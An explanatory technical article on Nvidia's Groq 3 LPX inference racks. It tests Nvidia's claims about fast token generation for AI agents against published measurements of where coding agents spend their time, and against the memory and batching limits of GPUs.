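# Fast token generation for AI agents and Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX

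## What Nvidia announced and the case it made

Groq 3 LPX is a rack of 256 chips that Nvidia sells to data centres, mainly to generate the output of AI language models very quickly for each user. The chips are language processing units (LPUs), whose design Nvidia licensed from a smaller company, Groq (unrelated to SpaceX's chatbot Grok). They differ from the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia is best known for, which most companies use to train and run AI models. Nvidia markets LPX mainly for AI agents, programs that use a language model to work through a task in many steps, calling on tools along the way. The company argues that agents lose a great deal of time waiting for the model to write.

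### How a coding agent works

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why an online shop charges the wrong tax on refunds. The agent is a language model plus ordinary software that can search files, edit them and run tests. The model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often parts of words. At the start, the software sends the model about 12,000 tokens containing standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the developer's request. The model's context is all the text it takes into account at a given step.

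The model first processes this whole input in a phase called prefill. It can work on many tokens at once because all of them are already there. For each token, the model computes intermediate results called keys and values, which the machine stores in the KV cache because the model will need them again later.

The next phase is decode, in which the model generates its output. Each new token depends on the tokens before it, so the model generates them one at a time and rereads the KV cache for each one. The time to first token, which is the user's wait between sending the request and seeing the reply begin, includes prefill. The speed of the rest of the reply depends on decode.

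In this case the model's first reply is only a short request to search the code for the word "refund". The software runs the search and adds the results to the context, and the model continues from there. This cycle of generating text, calling a tool, reading the result and continuing is called the agent loop. The repair might go as follows, using invented round figures.

| Turn | The model generates | The tool returns | Context afterwards |
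|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 tokens: a request to search the code | 800 tokens of search results | 13,000 tokens |
| 2 | 300 tokens: a request to open two files | 9,700 tokens of code | 23,000 tokens |
| 3 | 1,500 tokens: reasoning and a first correction | 100 tokens confirming the edit | 24,600 tokens |
| 4 | 100 tokens: a request to run the tests | 2,300 tokens of error messages | 27,000 tokens |
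| 5 | 900 tokens: reasoning, a second correction, another test run | 100 tokens: the tests pass | 28,000 tokens |
| 6 | 200 tokens: a summary for the developer | nothing | 28,200 tokens |

Over the whole job, the model reads 25,000 tokens and writes 3,200. If the machine keeps the KV cache between turns, it prefills the 25,000 input tokens in six portions, one before each turn. Ordinary decoding produces one token per step, so the 3,200 output tokens take 3,200 sequential steps. The searches and test runs add more time, during which the model generates nothing.

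Real sessions can run far longer. Nvidia describes contexts that grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens over hundreds of turns, because each turn's output stays in the context for later turns. Nebius, which rents out AI computing, says a single task can take dozens of model calls, each of which has to wait for the one before.

### The announcement of 24 August

On 24 August, at the Hot Chips conference on processor design in Palo Alto, California, Nvidia (2026) announced that Groq 3 LPX was in full production. The company presented LPX as an extension of Vera Rubin NVL72, its current rack of GPUs, not a replacement for it. Nvidia wrote in a blog post for the conference that the GPUs process the large contexts and LPX speeds up decode. Running different parts of the work on different machines is called disaggregation.

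LPX is meant to raise per-user speed, which Nvidia calls interactivity: the number of output tokens per second that one user or agent receives. The headline figure was 3,400 tokens per second, from a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Nvidia also said LPX would let agents finish tasks such as coding "in minutes versus hours".

Nvidia did not define "full production". In the chip trade, the phrase ordinarily means that factories are making a product in volume, after samples and trial runs. That fits what ServeTheHome reported from Nvidia's talk at the conference, where one theme was making the rack and its trays suitable for mass production and reliable once assembled. A product can be in full production before developers can use it, and in August most developer access to LPX racks was still to come.

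Nvidia named Nebius as the first cloud company to adopt LPX. Nebius was still planning to bring the racks to Token Factory, its service for running openly available models for paying developers. It wrote that LPX "will run" on the same platform as its existing service, at first for only some models. Customers would switch to it by picking a different model from the list, without having to learn new software or sign a new contract.

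Groq itself, which still runs its own cloud business, announced that it would be among the first adopters and that it was working with the computer maker Dell on the installation. Groq says that more than six million developers have built on its cloud and that no other team has run LPUs in production at scale. Groq, too, described the new racks as capacity it would bring online later.

Nvidia also named two better-known companies in its publicity that day, but it did not list either as an LPX customer. CoreWeave, another cloud company, had put Nvidia's networking equipment into production, and SpaceXAI planned to use Nvidia's Vera CPUs, which are general-purpose processors. Both products belong to the wider Vera Rubin family.

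The speed test used a machine that Nvidia had set up in its own data centre, not one belonging to a customer. StorageReview pointed out that the figure came from a private, pre-release connection. The press release ends with the usual legal caution that Nvidia will offer many of the products and features described on a "when-and-if-available basis".

Nvidia's quarterly results of 17 November, reproduced in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026), listed Nebius among the partners running Vera Rubin NVL72 racks, the GPU racks that LPX is supposed to stand beside. In early December, though, Nebius's LPX page was still written in the future tense, and no news report had described a live LPX service at Nebius, Groq or anywhere else. Private trials may well be under way, but on the public evidence an ordinary developer cannot yet buy tokens from an LPX rack.

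In a technical post of 2 December, Nvidia (2026) proposed another use for LPX, in quantum error correction. This means catching a quantum computer's mistakes while it runs, which also requires very quick responses.

### How Nvidia came to sell a Groq design

Groq built its LPUs for inference, which means running a trained model rather than training one. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed the technology and hired Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and its president, Sunny Madra. Press reports put the price at $20 billion, and *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* (Wheatley, 2026) repeated that figure.

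This deal was formally a licence, but journalists disagree on what to call it. 樊 (2026), in *英伟达宣布Groq 3 LPX量产* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, described it as the largest acquisition in Nvidia's history. Nvidia acknowledges in its press release that it uses the names Groq and LPU under licence from Groq, Inc. Groq remains a separate company and raised $650 million in June, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Inference chip startup Groq raises $650M to grow its cloud platform*. It is preparing to install racks that Nvidia built on Groq's technology.

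Nvidia first showed the result on 16 March 2026 at GTC, its developer conference in San Jose. Most of the attention there went to Rubin, the new GPU, although SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts the Groq 3 language processing unit, a dedicated inference chip* (2026) suggested that the LPU might matter more. Three months is very little time to produce a chip, and Techzine's *Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) offers the likely explanation that Groq had done most of the development before the deal. According to 3DTested, a technology site, Nvidia planned at that point to ship the product in the third quarter of 2026, with Samsung making the chips, which would mean the August announcement came on schedule.

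Nvidia had already made much of its August pitch in March. Ian Buck, its vice president for hyperscale and high-performance computing, described the LPU as a coprocessor that would help the Rubin GPU with every token. Nvidia was targeting up to 1,500 tokens per second for agents that communicate with one another. Techzine explained that 100 tokens per second feels fast enough to a person reading along but would be extremely slow for agents exchanging messages all day.

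Nvidia also claimed that LPX and Vera Rubin together would deliver 35 times the throughput per megawatt, where throughput means total output tokens per second across all of a machine's users. Nebius gave the terms of that comparison in August. The baseline is GB200 NVL72, an older Nvidia GPU rack. The figure is a projected upper limit for models with two trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) that work with long contexts and short delays.

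### The five premises

Nvidia's case for LPX is spread over the press release, the technical posts and the statements of partners. Its conclusion is that a company which serves AI models to agents should buy LPX racks to use alongside its GPU racks. The argument can be broken down into five premises. Without the first, the speed of the chips would hardly matter to agents. If only the fifth were false, the company would still want very fast tokens, but it might do better to buy the hardware from someone else.

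1. Agents spend much of their time waiting for generated tokens. The model writes one token at a time, so in Nvidia's account even a tiny delay multiplies over a long chain of steps. The company's example is an agent that has read hundreds of files and now generates 5,000 tokens of reasoning and output. At 100 tokens per second this takes 50 seconds, and at the speed LPX reached in the test about 1.5 seconds. Nvidia puts today's most popular agent tools nearer to 60 tokens per second, at which the same output would take 83 seconds.

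2. GPUs alone cannot give each user very fast tokens economically. An operator spreads the cost of a GPU rack by having it process many requests together, and the number it handles in one step is the batch size. According to Nvidia, the highest per-user speeds require very small batches. Several chips can share the work on each token to save time, but with so little work to share, coordinating them can cost more time than the sharing saves. Nvidia sells far more GPUs than LPUs and words this premise gently. It refers to a "traditional tradeoff between speed and throughput", which the two kinds of chip are designed to remove when they work together.

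3. LPX can give each user very fast tokens, even with long contexts. Its chips keep the data they need in very fast memory on the chips themselves, and they follow a timetable that software has worked out in advance. Nvidia points to the test result, which it obtained with a context of 100,000 tokens, and expects the speed to hold for contexts several times as long. For the largest models it proposes to divide the work between LPX and Vera Rubin.

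4. Customers will pay for the speed. As 樊 reported in August, Nvidia says that cloud companies can charge a higher premium for fast tokens. In March it had put a number on the opportunity, and a large one: ten times the revenue for data-centre operators who combine LPX with Vera Rubin. Nebius and Groq would be among the first to find out, since both intend to sell LPX's output to developers.

5. LPX does all this better than rival chips. Nvidia claims that LPX makes agents four times as responsive as "the nearest alternative platform", which it does not name in the press release. In March Techzine saw only one close equivalent, the chips of Cerebras, a company that also specialises in very fast token generation. Cerebras has since become a partner as well as a competitor: on 1 December Nvidia and Cerebras announced joint systems in which Nvidia's GPUs handle prefill and Cerebras's machines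 handle decode, the phase for which Nvidia also sells LPX.

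## How token speed limits the time an agent takes

Nvidia's first premise is that agents spend much of their time waiting for generated tokens. A faster chip shortens only that wait, so the value of the speed depends on the wait's share of total task time. Researchers have measured this share for coding agents several times since late 2025, with results ranging from about a third to nearly all.

### Four measures of speed

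Per-user speed measures how fast tokens arrive once the reply begins. Benchmarkers usually calculate it from the gap between tokens, so a gap of 10 milliseconds means 100 tokens per second. The time to first token includes network delay, any queue at the data centre, and prefill. End-to-end time runs from sending a request to receiving its last token. A rack can have high throughput but low per-user speed. For example, a rack that sends 50 tokens per second to each of 1,000 users has a throughput of 50,000 tokens per second.

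Not all benchmarks define speed the same way, and Artificial Analysis changed its definition on 3 November 2026. Its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* now defines "output speed" as a request's output tokens divided by its full duration, including the time to first token. The firm measured LPX at 3,431 tokens per second before the change, so that figure is not directly comparable with the speeds it publishes now.

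*About InferenceX*, a benchmark guide from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, defines two measures of token speed. "Interactivity" starts counting when generation begins, while "E2E normalized interactivity" divides the output tokens by the duration of the whole request. The difference matters most for short replies. If a 500-token reply starts after one second, generating it at 3,431 tokens per second gives the user 436 tokens per second over the whole request, and generating it at 60 gives 54. The one-second wait reduces a 57-fold difference in speed to an eightfold one.

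Neither version includes the time tools take. Artificial Analysis excludes it even from the end-to-end time it reports for a session of many turns. This makes sense for comparing providers, who do not control how long a customer's tests run, but a developer waiting for a finished job also waits for the tools.

### From tokens to whole tasks

For an agent that works through its turns one after another, the waits simply add up:

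task time = the sum, over all turns, of (time to first token + output tokens ÷ per-user speed + tool time)

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, estimates durations in almost the same way. It adds together generation time, prefill time, tool time and network overhead.

Nvidia's example of an agent that generates 5,000 tokens counts only generation time, which is 83 seconds at 60 tokens per second, or about 1.5 seconds at the 3,431 tokens per second that LPX reached with a fairly small model. If the agent also waits one second for the first token and then runs a test suite for 30 seconds, the turn takes 114 seconds at 60 tokens per second and 32 seconds at 3,431. That is still a large saving, but generating tokens 57 times as fast makes the whole turn only 3.5 times as fast.

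Most turns are shorter than that, and a task has many of them. In a hypothetical example, a coding task has 200 turns. In each turn, the agent waits 1 second for the first token, generates 500 tokens and then waits 4 seconds for a tool. It generates 100,000 tokens in total. Waiting for first tokens and tools takes 1,000 seconds, or 16.7 minutes, whatever the decoding speed.

| Per-user speed (tokens per second) | Decoding | First tokens and tools | Whole task | Speed-up over the first row |
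|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 27.8 min | 16.7 min | 44.4 min | |
| 100 | 16.7 min | 16.7 min | 33.3 min | 1.3 times |
| 500 | 3.3 min | 16.7 min | 20.0 min | 2.2 times |
| 1,000 | 1.7 min | 16.7 min | 18.3 min | 2.4 times |
| 3,431 | 0.5 min | 16.7 min | 17.2 min | 2.6 times |

Decoding is 57 times as fast in the last row as in the first, but the task is only 2.6 times as fast. Raising the speed from 60 to 500 tokens per second saves 24 minutes, while raising it nearly sevenfold after that saves less than 3 more minutes.

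Nvidia claims that LPX makes agents four times as responsive as the nearest alternative. If this means four times the per-user speed, the alternative runs at about 860 tokens per second and would finish this task in 18.6 minutes, compared with 17.2 minutes for LPX.

### The "minutes versus hours" claim

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the general argument in 1967, and engineers now call the result Amdahl's law. Suppose that decoding takes a fraction p of the original task time and becomes s times as fast. The rest of the task takes as long as before, so

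overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

In the illustration, decoding takes 27.8 of the 44.4 minutes, so p is 0.625. With s at 57, the speed-up is 2.6. If decoding were infinitely fast, p ÷ s would be zero and the speed-up would reach its maximum of 1 ÷ (1 − p), or about 2.7. A chip that speeds up only decoding therefore cannot bring this task below 16.7 minutes.

Nvidia claimed that LPX enables coding "in minutes versus hours" but named no task, model or baseline. The claim would be literally true of a two-hour job with the same mix of work as the illustration, which would take 46 minutes. Most readers probably imagine a larger speed-up, such as two hours cut to ten minutes. At LPX's measured speed, that twelvefold speed-up is possible only if decoding fills at least 93 percent of the original two hours. All searches, edits, test runs and waits for a first token would then have to fit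 into about 8 minutes, or 2.4 seconds per turn over 200 turns.

Long reasoning is the easiest way for token generation to take up most of an agent's time. Many models write out their working in output tokens before they answer or act. If the agent in the illustration generates 2,500 tokens per turn instead of 500, the task takes 2 hours and 36 minutes at 60 tokens per second but only 19 minutes at 3,431, so Nvidia's phrase is accurate for an agent like that.

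*Exstill* (2026), which describes a chip design for very fast decoding, makes the case for such agents. It assumes that an agent's delay is the total time of its turns and that each turn consists of decoding. To reduce this delay, operators who run models on GPUs shorten the reasoning or choose a model that reasons less, and lose some accuracy. On the proposed chip, a conversational agent's turn would take 57 milliseconds, so the customer's own pace would become the limit. Nvidia similarly argues that faster generation gives an agent more time to test code and check its results. The table doesn't show this benefit because it holds the number of tokens fixed. The argument for fast decoding holds only where the agent's tools are also fast, which can be measured for coding agents.

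### Where coding agents spend their time

The best evidence on everyday use comes from *TraceLab*, in which Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected logs of their own daily work with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI. The logs cover 43 developers, 4,265 sessions and about 357,000 model calls between September 2025 and June 2026. On average, the agent made nearly nine model calls per developer request.

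Those requests took a total of 2,783 hours, counting only the time when the agent was working. Tools accounted for 59.8 percent of that time and the model for 41.0 percent (the sum exceeds 100, presumably because the two sometimes overlap). If the model had responded instantly every time, the requests would still have taken about 1,660 hours, so a faster model could have made the agent at most 1.7 times as fast.

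The median request looks quite different from the total, though. It took 38 seconds, and the median times were 29 seconds for the model and only 0.3 seconds for tools. Tool calls longer than a minute made up 4 percent of calls but 85 percent of tool time. Nearly nine-tenths of the tool execution time that Codex recorded went to a call that agents use to wait for an earlier command to finish, or to interrupt it. So a developer with a quick question waits mostly for the model, while one who has the agent build and test a large program may wait mostly for the build and tests. The developers in this study were computer systems researchers, who may run more long jobs than most.

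The logs also support Nvidia's figure of 60 tokens per second, since Codex decoded at a median of 61.3. But its median turn had only 184 output tokens, which take 3 seconds at that speed. Zhu and colleagues estimate the time to first token at 3.1 seconds, so about half of the model's time in such a turn passes before decoding starts, and faster decoding would not shorten that half.

Benchmarks give researchers more control, since they can rerun the same tasks and time every part. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude Code on tasks from SWE-rebench, a collection of real software repairs. It did 111 runs with the model GLM-4.7-Flash on a local GPU and 33 with Claude Haiku 4.5 over the internet. The model accounted for 40 to 45 percent of the time and tools for 13 to 24 percent. The remaining 31 to 48 percent was start-up, mostly preparing the container, the sealed-off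 environment in which the agent works.

An operator can avoid much of that start-up time by keeping containers ready. Excluding start-up raises the model's average share of the time to about 80 percent with Haiku and 65 percent with GLM. How well these runs support Nvidia's premise therefore depends on whether start-up time is counted.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems*, compared three open-source agents, OpenHands, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw. They took 20 tasks from each of three benchmarks, covering software repair, command-line work and research, and ran each task five times with a small Qwen model on one GPU. On average, tools took 13 to 48 percent of the time across agents and benchmarks, and the harness, the software that runs the agent loop around the model, took up to 9 percent. Park and colleagues conclude that delays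 outside the model "frequently dominate execution time". That claim is stronger than their averages support, since tools never account for half the time, but a few tool calls take far longer than the rest, and individual tasks can be much worse than the average.

*Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports results much closer to Nvidia's. The team ran Claude Code on five benchmarks with two models, including Gemma 4 31B, which was also used in the LPX speed test. The model took 71 to 98 percent of the time, and decoding took 91 to 98.6 percent of that. On the two benchmarks of software and command-line tasks, tools took at most just under 18 percent of the time. The least favourable of these figures together imply that decoding took about 75 percent of the time on such tasks, so faster decoding could speed them up by at most four times. For DABStep, a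 set of data-analysis tasks, the same calculation gives 87 percent or more and a maximum speedup of about eight times. Some of those runs could plausibly go from hours to minutes.

Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, tested a simple coding agent on two machines. On the machine with the slower GPU, running code took 25 percent of the agent's time on one benchmark and 38 percent on another. On the machine with the faster GPU, it took up to 65 percent.

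The table gives the ceiling that each set of measurements implies if the model's time fell to zero.

| Measurements | What ran | Model's share of the time | Ceiling on the speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Code and Codex in everyday use | 41% | 1.7 times |
| Zheng and colleagues, with start-up | Claude Code on software repairs | 40–45% | 1.7–1.8 times |
| Zheng and colleagues, without start-up | The same runs | 65–80% | 2.9–5 times |
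| Park and colleagues | Three open-source agents | At most 52–87% | At most 2.1–7.7 times |
| Raj and colleagues, slower GPU | A simple coding agent | 62–75% | 2.6–4 times |
| Raj and colleagues, faster GPU | The same agent | As low as 35% | As low as 1.5 times |
| Yuan and colleagues | Claude Code on software and command-line tasks | At least 82% | At least 5.6 times |

These ceilings overstate how much fast chips can help, because the model's time includes waiting for first tokens as well as decoding. Nvidia's premise holds in that coding agents spend a large part of their time, often the largest part, on the model. But only the last row's ceiling is near a twelvefold speed-up, and the ceiling for everyday use as a whole is well below twofold.

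### Why the shares differ

Part of the disagreement comes from different starting speeds. In Yuan and colleagues' set-up, the Qwen model generated 30 to 34 tokens per second for each request, roughly half the speed of Codex in everyday use. Slower decoding takes up a larger share of a task's time, so if decoding takes 75 percent of the time at 30 tokens per second, it takes 60 percent at 60 tokens per second.

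So the model's share of an agent's time depends on the hardware as well as the kind of work, and it shrinks as chips improve. This is probably why tools took up a much larger share of the time on the faster machine that Raj and colleagues tested. The two machines also had different CPUs, which may explain some of the change. But the model's share also fell, from 88 to 77 percent, for a mathematics agent whose tool ran on an outside company's servers, where the local CPU should matter little.

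The length of the model's output matters just as much. In tests by Yuan and colleagues with reasoning switched on, reasoning made up 46 to 68 percent of Gemma's output tokens and 29 to 41 percent of Qwen's. In Zhu and colleagues' logs of everyday use, turns averaged 690 output tokens for Claude Code and 415 for Codex, and nine in ten stayed below about 1,700 and 940 respectively. The illustration's "minutes versus hours" held at 2,500 tokens per turn, which would be unusual in those logs.

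The time spent on tools also depends on what the tools do. Reading a file takes a fraction of a second, but a test suite can run for minutes. In the runs by Zheng and colleagues, tests made up 73 percent of the time that Haiku's agent spent on commands and 45 percent of GLM's. Nearly all the GLM runs included stretches in which the agent ran the same tests at least three times in a row, and in one case it did so 56 times. By contrast, the only tool in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, is a quick run of the generated code. *JS$^2$* (2026), a paper on scheduling requests from agents, puts the model's share of the time there at 99.87 percent.

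The spread is just as wide outside coding. In the same paper, the model takes 60 to 72 percent of the time in web search. In *SPORK* (2026), which is about starting tool calls sooner, tools take 16 percent of the time on simulated business databases and 37 percent on a hard web-research benchmark. Half of the tool calls in that benchmark finished within 1.2 seconds, but the slowest 5 percent took 70 seconds or more.

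Raj and colleagues found that searching a large document collection took 81 to 89 percent of the time, and that calculating the shapes of heavy molecules took 85 to 88 percent. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had agents find, sometimes retrain, and operate specialist scientific models. Running code also took most of the time in that study. LPX would make little difference to the total time for work like this.

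Other jobs consist almost entirely of models generating text for one another. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compares software-engineering tasks on two kinds of hardware. With several agents working together, a task took an average of 1 hour 44 minutes on a server and 5 hours 50 minutes on a workstation. The workstation took longer mainly because its GPU generated text more slowly.

An operator could also try to speed up the tools with faster processors, but the gain is limited. In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) more than doubled a CPU's clock speed, from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz, while agents worked on command-line tasks. The speed-up was 1.15 times with one agent and 1.34 times with eight at once.

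Decoding takes up most of the model's time, even though agents read far more than they write, because most of the input is cached. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, 85 to 99.5 percent of the input tokens were already in the KV cache, so each turn had to prefill only the new ones. Prefill took less than a tenth of the model's time.

This depends on having enough memory. When Yuan and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous agents from 15 to 20, the GPUs could no longer hold every agent's cache, and the share of input found in the cache fell from 99 to 17 percent. Prefill per request rose from 0.5 to 2.2 seconds. Generation also slowed, from 30 to 17 tokens per second for each request, because the same chips had to do the extra prefill.

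"Tool time" can include a lot of token generation. Coding agents can hand part of a job to a subagent, which is another model run with its own context. Yuan and colleagues count the subagent's entire run as a tool call of the main agent. On one benchmark of general research questions, such calls took between 5 and 15 minutes on average, depending on the model. In the runs by Zheng and colleagues, subagents accounted for 17 percent of Haiku's tool time. Faster tokens would shorten these calls too, so the tool shares somewhat overstate the time that a chip like LPX cannot shorten.

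### Overhead between the turns

Even in the model's share of the time, some of the delay comes from outside the model. OpenAI found that model speed was "just part of the equation" for its fast coding model GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, according to *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark*. The company cut the overhead of each round trip between the user's computer and the server by 80 percent, and the time to first token by half.

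OpenAI's *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets* reports that a first round of fixes improved the time to first token by close to 45 percent, but this was not enough. Users still had to wait for the CPUs that handled their requests before they could use the GPUs. The remaining problem was that OpenAI's service treated each request from Codex as independent.

As models sped up, repeated round trips became a dominant source of delay, according to InfoQ (2026), a news site for programmers. OpenAI responded by keeping one connection open for the whole task and sending only what was new at each turn. *WebSocket Mode*, OpenAI's guide for developers, reports that tasks with 20 or more tool calls finished up to roughly 40 percent faster.

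In the illustrative task, decoding at 3,431 tokens per second takes only 29 seconds of the 17 minutes, so even infinitely fast decoding could save only 29 seconds more. Halving the time to first token would save 100 seconds. A cloud company that installs LPX therefore also has to speed up its own software, or its customers will see little of the benefit.

### Parallel agents, wordier models and human approval

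The formula adds up turns that run one after another, but many agents now run several subagents at once. The main agent then waits for the slowest subagent, so the sum should include only the longest chain of turns that depend on each other. Per-user speed still affects how long that chain takes. *DynAMO* (2026) studied industrial workflows in which the models and their coordination took 91 percent of the time. It found that running agents in parallel shortened the whole job by overlapping their reasoning, but each agent's own reasoning took as long as before.

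Running subagents in parallel is also an alternative to fast chips. If the illustrative task could be split perfectly among four subagents of 50 turns each, it would take 11 minutes at 60 tokens per second, compared with 17 minutes for a single agent at 3,431 tokens per second. Four subagents at the higher speed would take just over 4 minutes. Real tasks seldom split perfectly, and each subagent has to read its own share of the background first.

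Running more agents at once also puts more load on the machine. In *JS$^2$*, the main delay in the model's time shifts from decoding to queueing as the number of simultaneous requests grows. Park and colleagues saw this on a single GPU with 32 active sessions. Because memory was short, the GPU typically worked on only 22 requests at a time, and the slowest 5 percent of requests queued for at least 7.9 seconds. Measures of per-user speed that start at the first token exclude this wait, since it happens before then.

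Tools can also run while the model is generating tokens, in which case the formula overstates the wait. *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025) describes software that does this by guessing which tool the model will call next and starting it early. Very fast decoding would leave less time for a slow tool to run during generation.

A model that generates tokens faster can still finish later if it needs more words or more turns. Yuan and colleagues ran Gemma with and without reasoning on a set of data-analysis tasks. It averaged 18 turns with reasoning and 109 without. Without reasoning, it kept trying to edit files, and 95 percent of its 2,757 edits failed. In the illustrative task, the more careful agent would take 44 minutes at 60 tokens per second. An agent at 3,431 tokens per second would take 103 minutes if it needed six times as many turns. The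 two would take the same time if the faster agent needed about 2.6 times as many turns.

Both versions of Gemma could run on the same chip, so this is not an argument against LPX itself. It matters to developers who give up a more capable model for a smaller one because the smaller one is available at high speed, and to anyone who reads benchmark tables. *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents on 153 app-development tasks, warns that an agent that fails early can look fast because it does less work.

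Comparing models by tokens per second can be misleading, because models split text into tokens differently. Artificial Analysis used to count every model's tokens by the same method, but since November it has used each provider's own count. A model that splits text into smaller pieces now gets a higher speed for producing the same words in the same time.

The slowest part of the loop is often waiting for the person. In the logs of Zhu and colleagues, waiting for the developer's next message took up 92 percent of the time that sessions were open. Many developers had left, but even with each gap capped at an hour, the share was 64 percent. These pauses come between requests, so they do not lengthen the agent's own work. Approvals do lengthen it, because many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command and cannot continue the task until someone answers.

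In Codex's logs, about 78 of 418 hours of tool time passed while the tools were not running. The typical delay was 0.13 seconds, but one call in a hundred was delayed by at least 10 seconds. Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals cause these long waits. Ten one-minute approvals would lengthen the illustrative task to 54 minutes at 60 tokens per second and 27 minutes at 3,431, so the speed-up would fall from 2.6 to 2 times.

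## Why faster tokens for each user reduce a GPU's total output

GPUs can generate tokens much faster than the 60 or so per second that Codex users typically get. An operator can raise each user's speed by serving fewer people on the same machine, but the machine then produces fewer tokens in total and each one costs more. Nvidia's second premise is that very fast tokens from GPUs alone cost too much to be worth selling. The cost rises because a GPU mostly moves data during decode.

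### The memory limit on per-user speed

A large model's parameters, or weights, do not fit in the small memory on the processor, so the GPU keeps them in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor in the same package. To generate each token for one user, a GPU running a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every token) has to move every weight from HBM to the processor, along with the user's KV cache.

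The calculation takes little time because each weight needs only one multiplication and one addition per token. A dense model with 31 billion parameters, the size of the Gemma model in the LPX speed test, needs about 62 billion operations per token. Nvidia's specification for Vera Rubin NVL72 gives a single Rubin GPU 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 19.2 terabytes per second. At those rates, the arithmetic takes 0.004 milliseconds and reading the weights takes 1.6 milliseconds, so the processor is idle more than 99 percent of the time. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical study from Nvidia's research division, likewise estimates that small batches use 1 percent or less of arithmetic capacity.

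Memory therefore sets an upper bound on speed. If each step produces one token, then

per-user speed ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (bytes of weights + bytes of KV cache)

At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the weights take up 31 gigabytes. If we ignore the KV cache, one Rubin GPU can generate at most 19,200 ÷ 31 = 619 tokens per second. At 16 bits, the weights take up 62 gigabytes and the limit is 310 tokens per second. At 4 bits, the limit would be about 1,240 tokens per second, but the lower precision might reduce accuracy.

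SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia was aiming for a higher memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second, but that memory makers were struggling to deliver it. That bandwidth would have raised the 8-bit bound to 710.

Real GPUs do not reach the bound. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, serving one user at a time, on four Nvidia GPUs whose bandwidths differ more than tenfold. It found that the more bandwidth a GPU had, the more expensive its tokens were, the opposite of what would be expected if only bandwidth mattered.

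### What batching shares and what it cannot share

Operators put the idle processor to work by batching. The GPU reads a weight once and applies it to every request in the batch, so the users share the cost of the read. With short contexts, additional users cost almost nothing at first. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, calculates the batch size at which arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights:

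critical batch size = bytes per parameter × operations per second ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

For the Rubin GPU at 8 bits, this comes to about 456 requests. In this idealised case, each of the 456 users would get 619 tokens per second, for a total throughput of about 282,000 tokens per second. Serving fewer users would make tokens more expensive without making them faster. There would be no trade-off between speed and throughput, and little reason to buy LPX.

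KV caches create the trade-off. Each cache belongs to one user's context, so every additional request adds its own reads to the step:

step time = (bytes of weights + batch size × bytes of KV cache per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

The table applies this to the 31-billion-parameter model at 8 bits on one Rubin GPU. The cache sizes are invented round figures of 0.25 gigabytes for a user with a short chat and 8 gigabytes for an agent late in a long session. Speeds are in tokens per second.

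| Users in the batch | Short chats: speed per user | Short chats: throughput | Long sessions: speed per user | Long sessions: throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 614 | 614 | 492 | 492 |
| 4 | 600 | 2,400 | 305 | 1,219 |
| 8 | 582 | 4,655 | 202 | 1,617 |
| 16 | 549 | 8,777 | 121 | 1,932 |
| 32 | 492 | 15,754 | 67 | 2,141 |

Going from one user to 32 multiplies throughput by 26 with short chats and slows each user by only a fifth. With long sessions, it multiplies throughput by just over four and leaves each user with about a seventh of the speed. Adding more users would barely help, because throughput in the last column cannot exceed 19,200 ÷ 8 = 2,400 tokens per second. The GPU also has no room for them, since the weights and 32 long caches fill 287 of its 288 gigabytes.

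Davies and colleagues found the same pattern in their model of eight chips running Llama 3 70B. When each user got about 43 tokens per second, total output was 48,000 tokens per second with contexts of 4,000 tokens but only 1,500 with contexts of 128,000, a 32-fold drop for contexts 32 times as long. Agents normally use long contexts, so the premise is strongest for the customers Nvidia is targeting.

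Larger batches hardly improve how well a language model's attention layers use the GPU, according to *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026). These layers relate each new token to the context, so they have to read the KV cache. The feed-forward layers, the model's other main part, contain most of its weights and benefit much more from larger batches.

Model designers can shrink the caches. Erdil describes how DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, compresses its stored keys and values. This takes far less memory but requires about four times as much arithmetic for attention, which is a worthwhile tradeoff when the GPU's processor would otherwise be idle.

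Most of the largest open models also use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sets of feed-forward weights, called experts. The GPU can generate a single user's tokens quickly because it reads only the experts those tokens use. But different users' tokens use different experts. If each token uses one expert in 32, chosen at random, Erdil's formula implies that a step for one user reads 3 percent of the expert weights and a step for 32 users reads 64 percent. Additional users therefore slow everyone down even when their contexts are short.

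*SiFAR* (Taneja, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) measured the combined effect on eight Nvidia H200s, which are older GPUs. It tested a dense Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts Qwen model with 397 billion. For both, raising the batch size from 1 to 256 made each token take more than 3.5 times as long. Total throughput therefore rose at most about 73-fold, while each user received tokens at less than 30 percent of the original speed.

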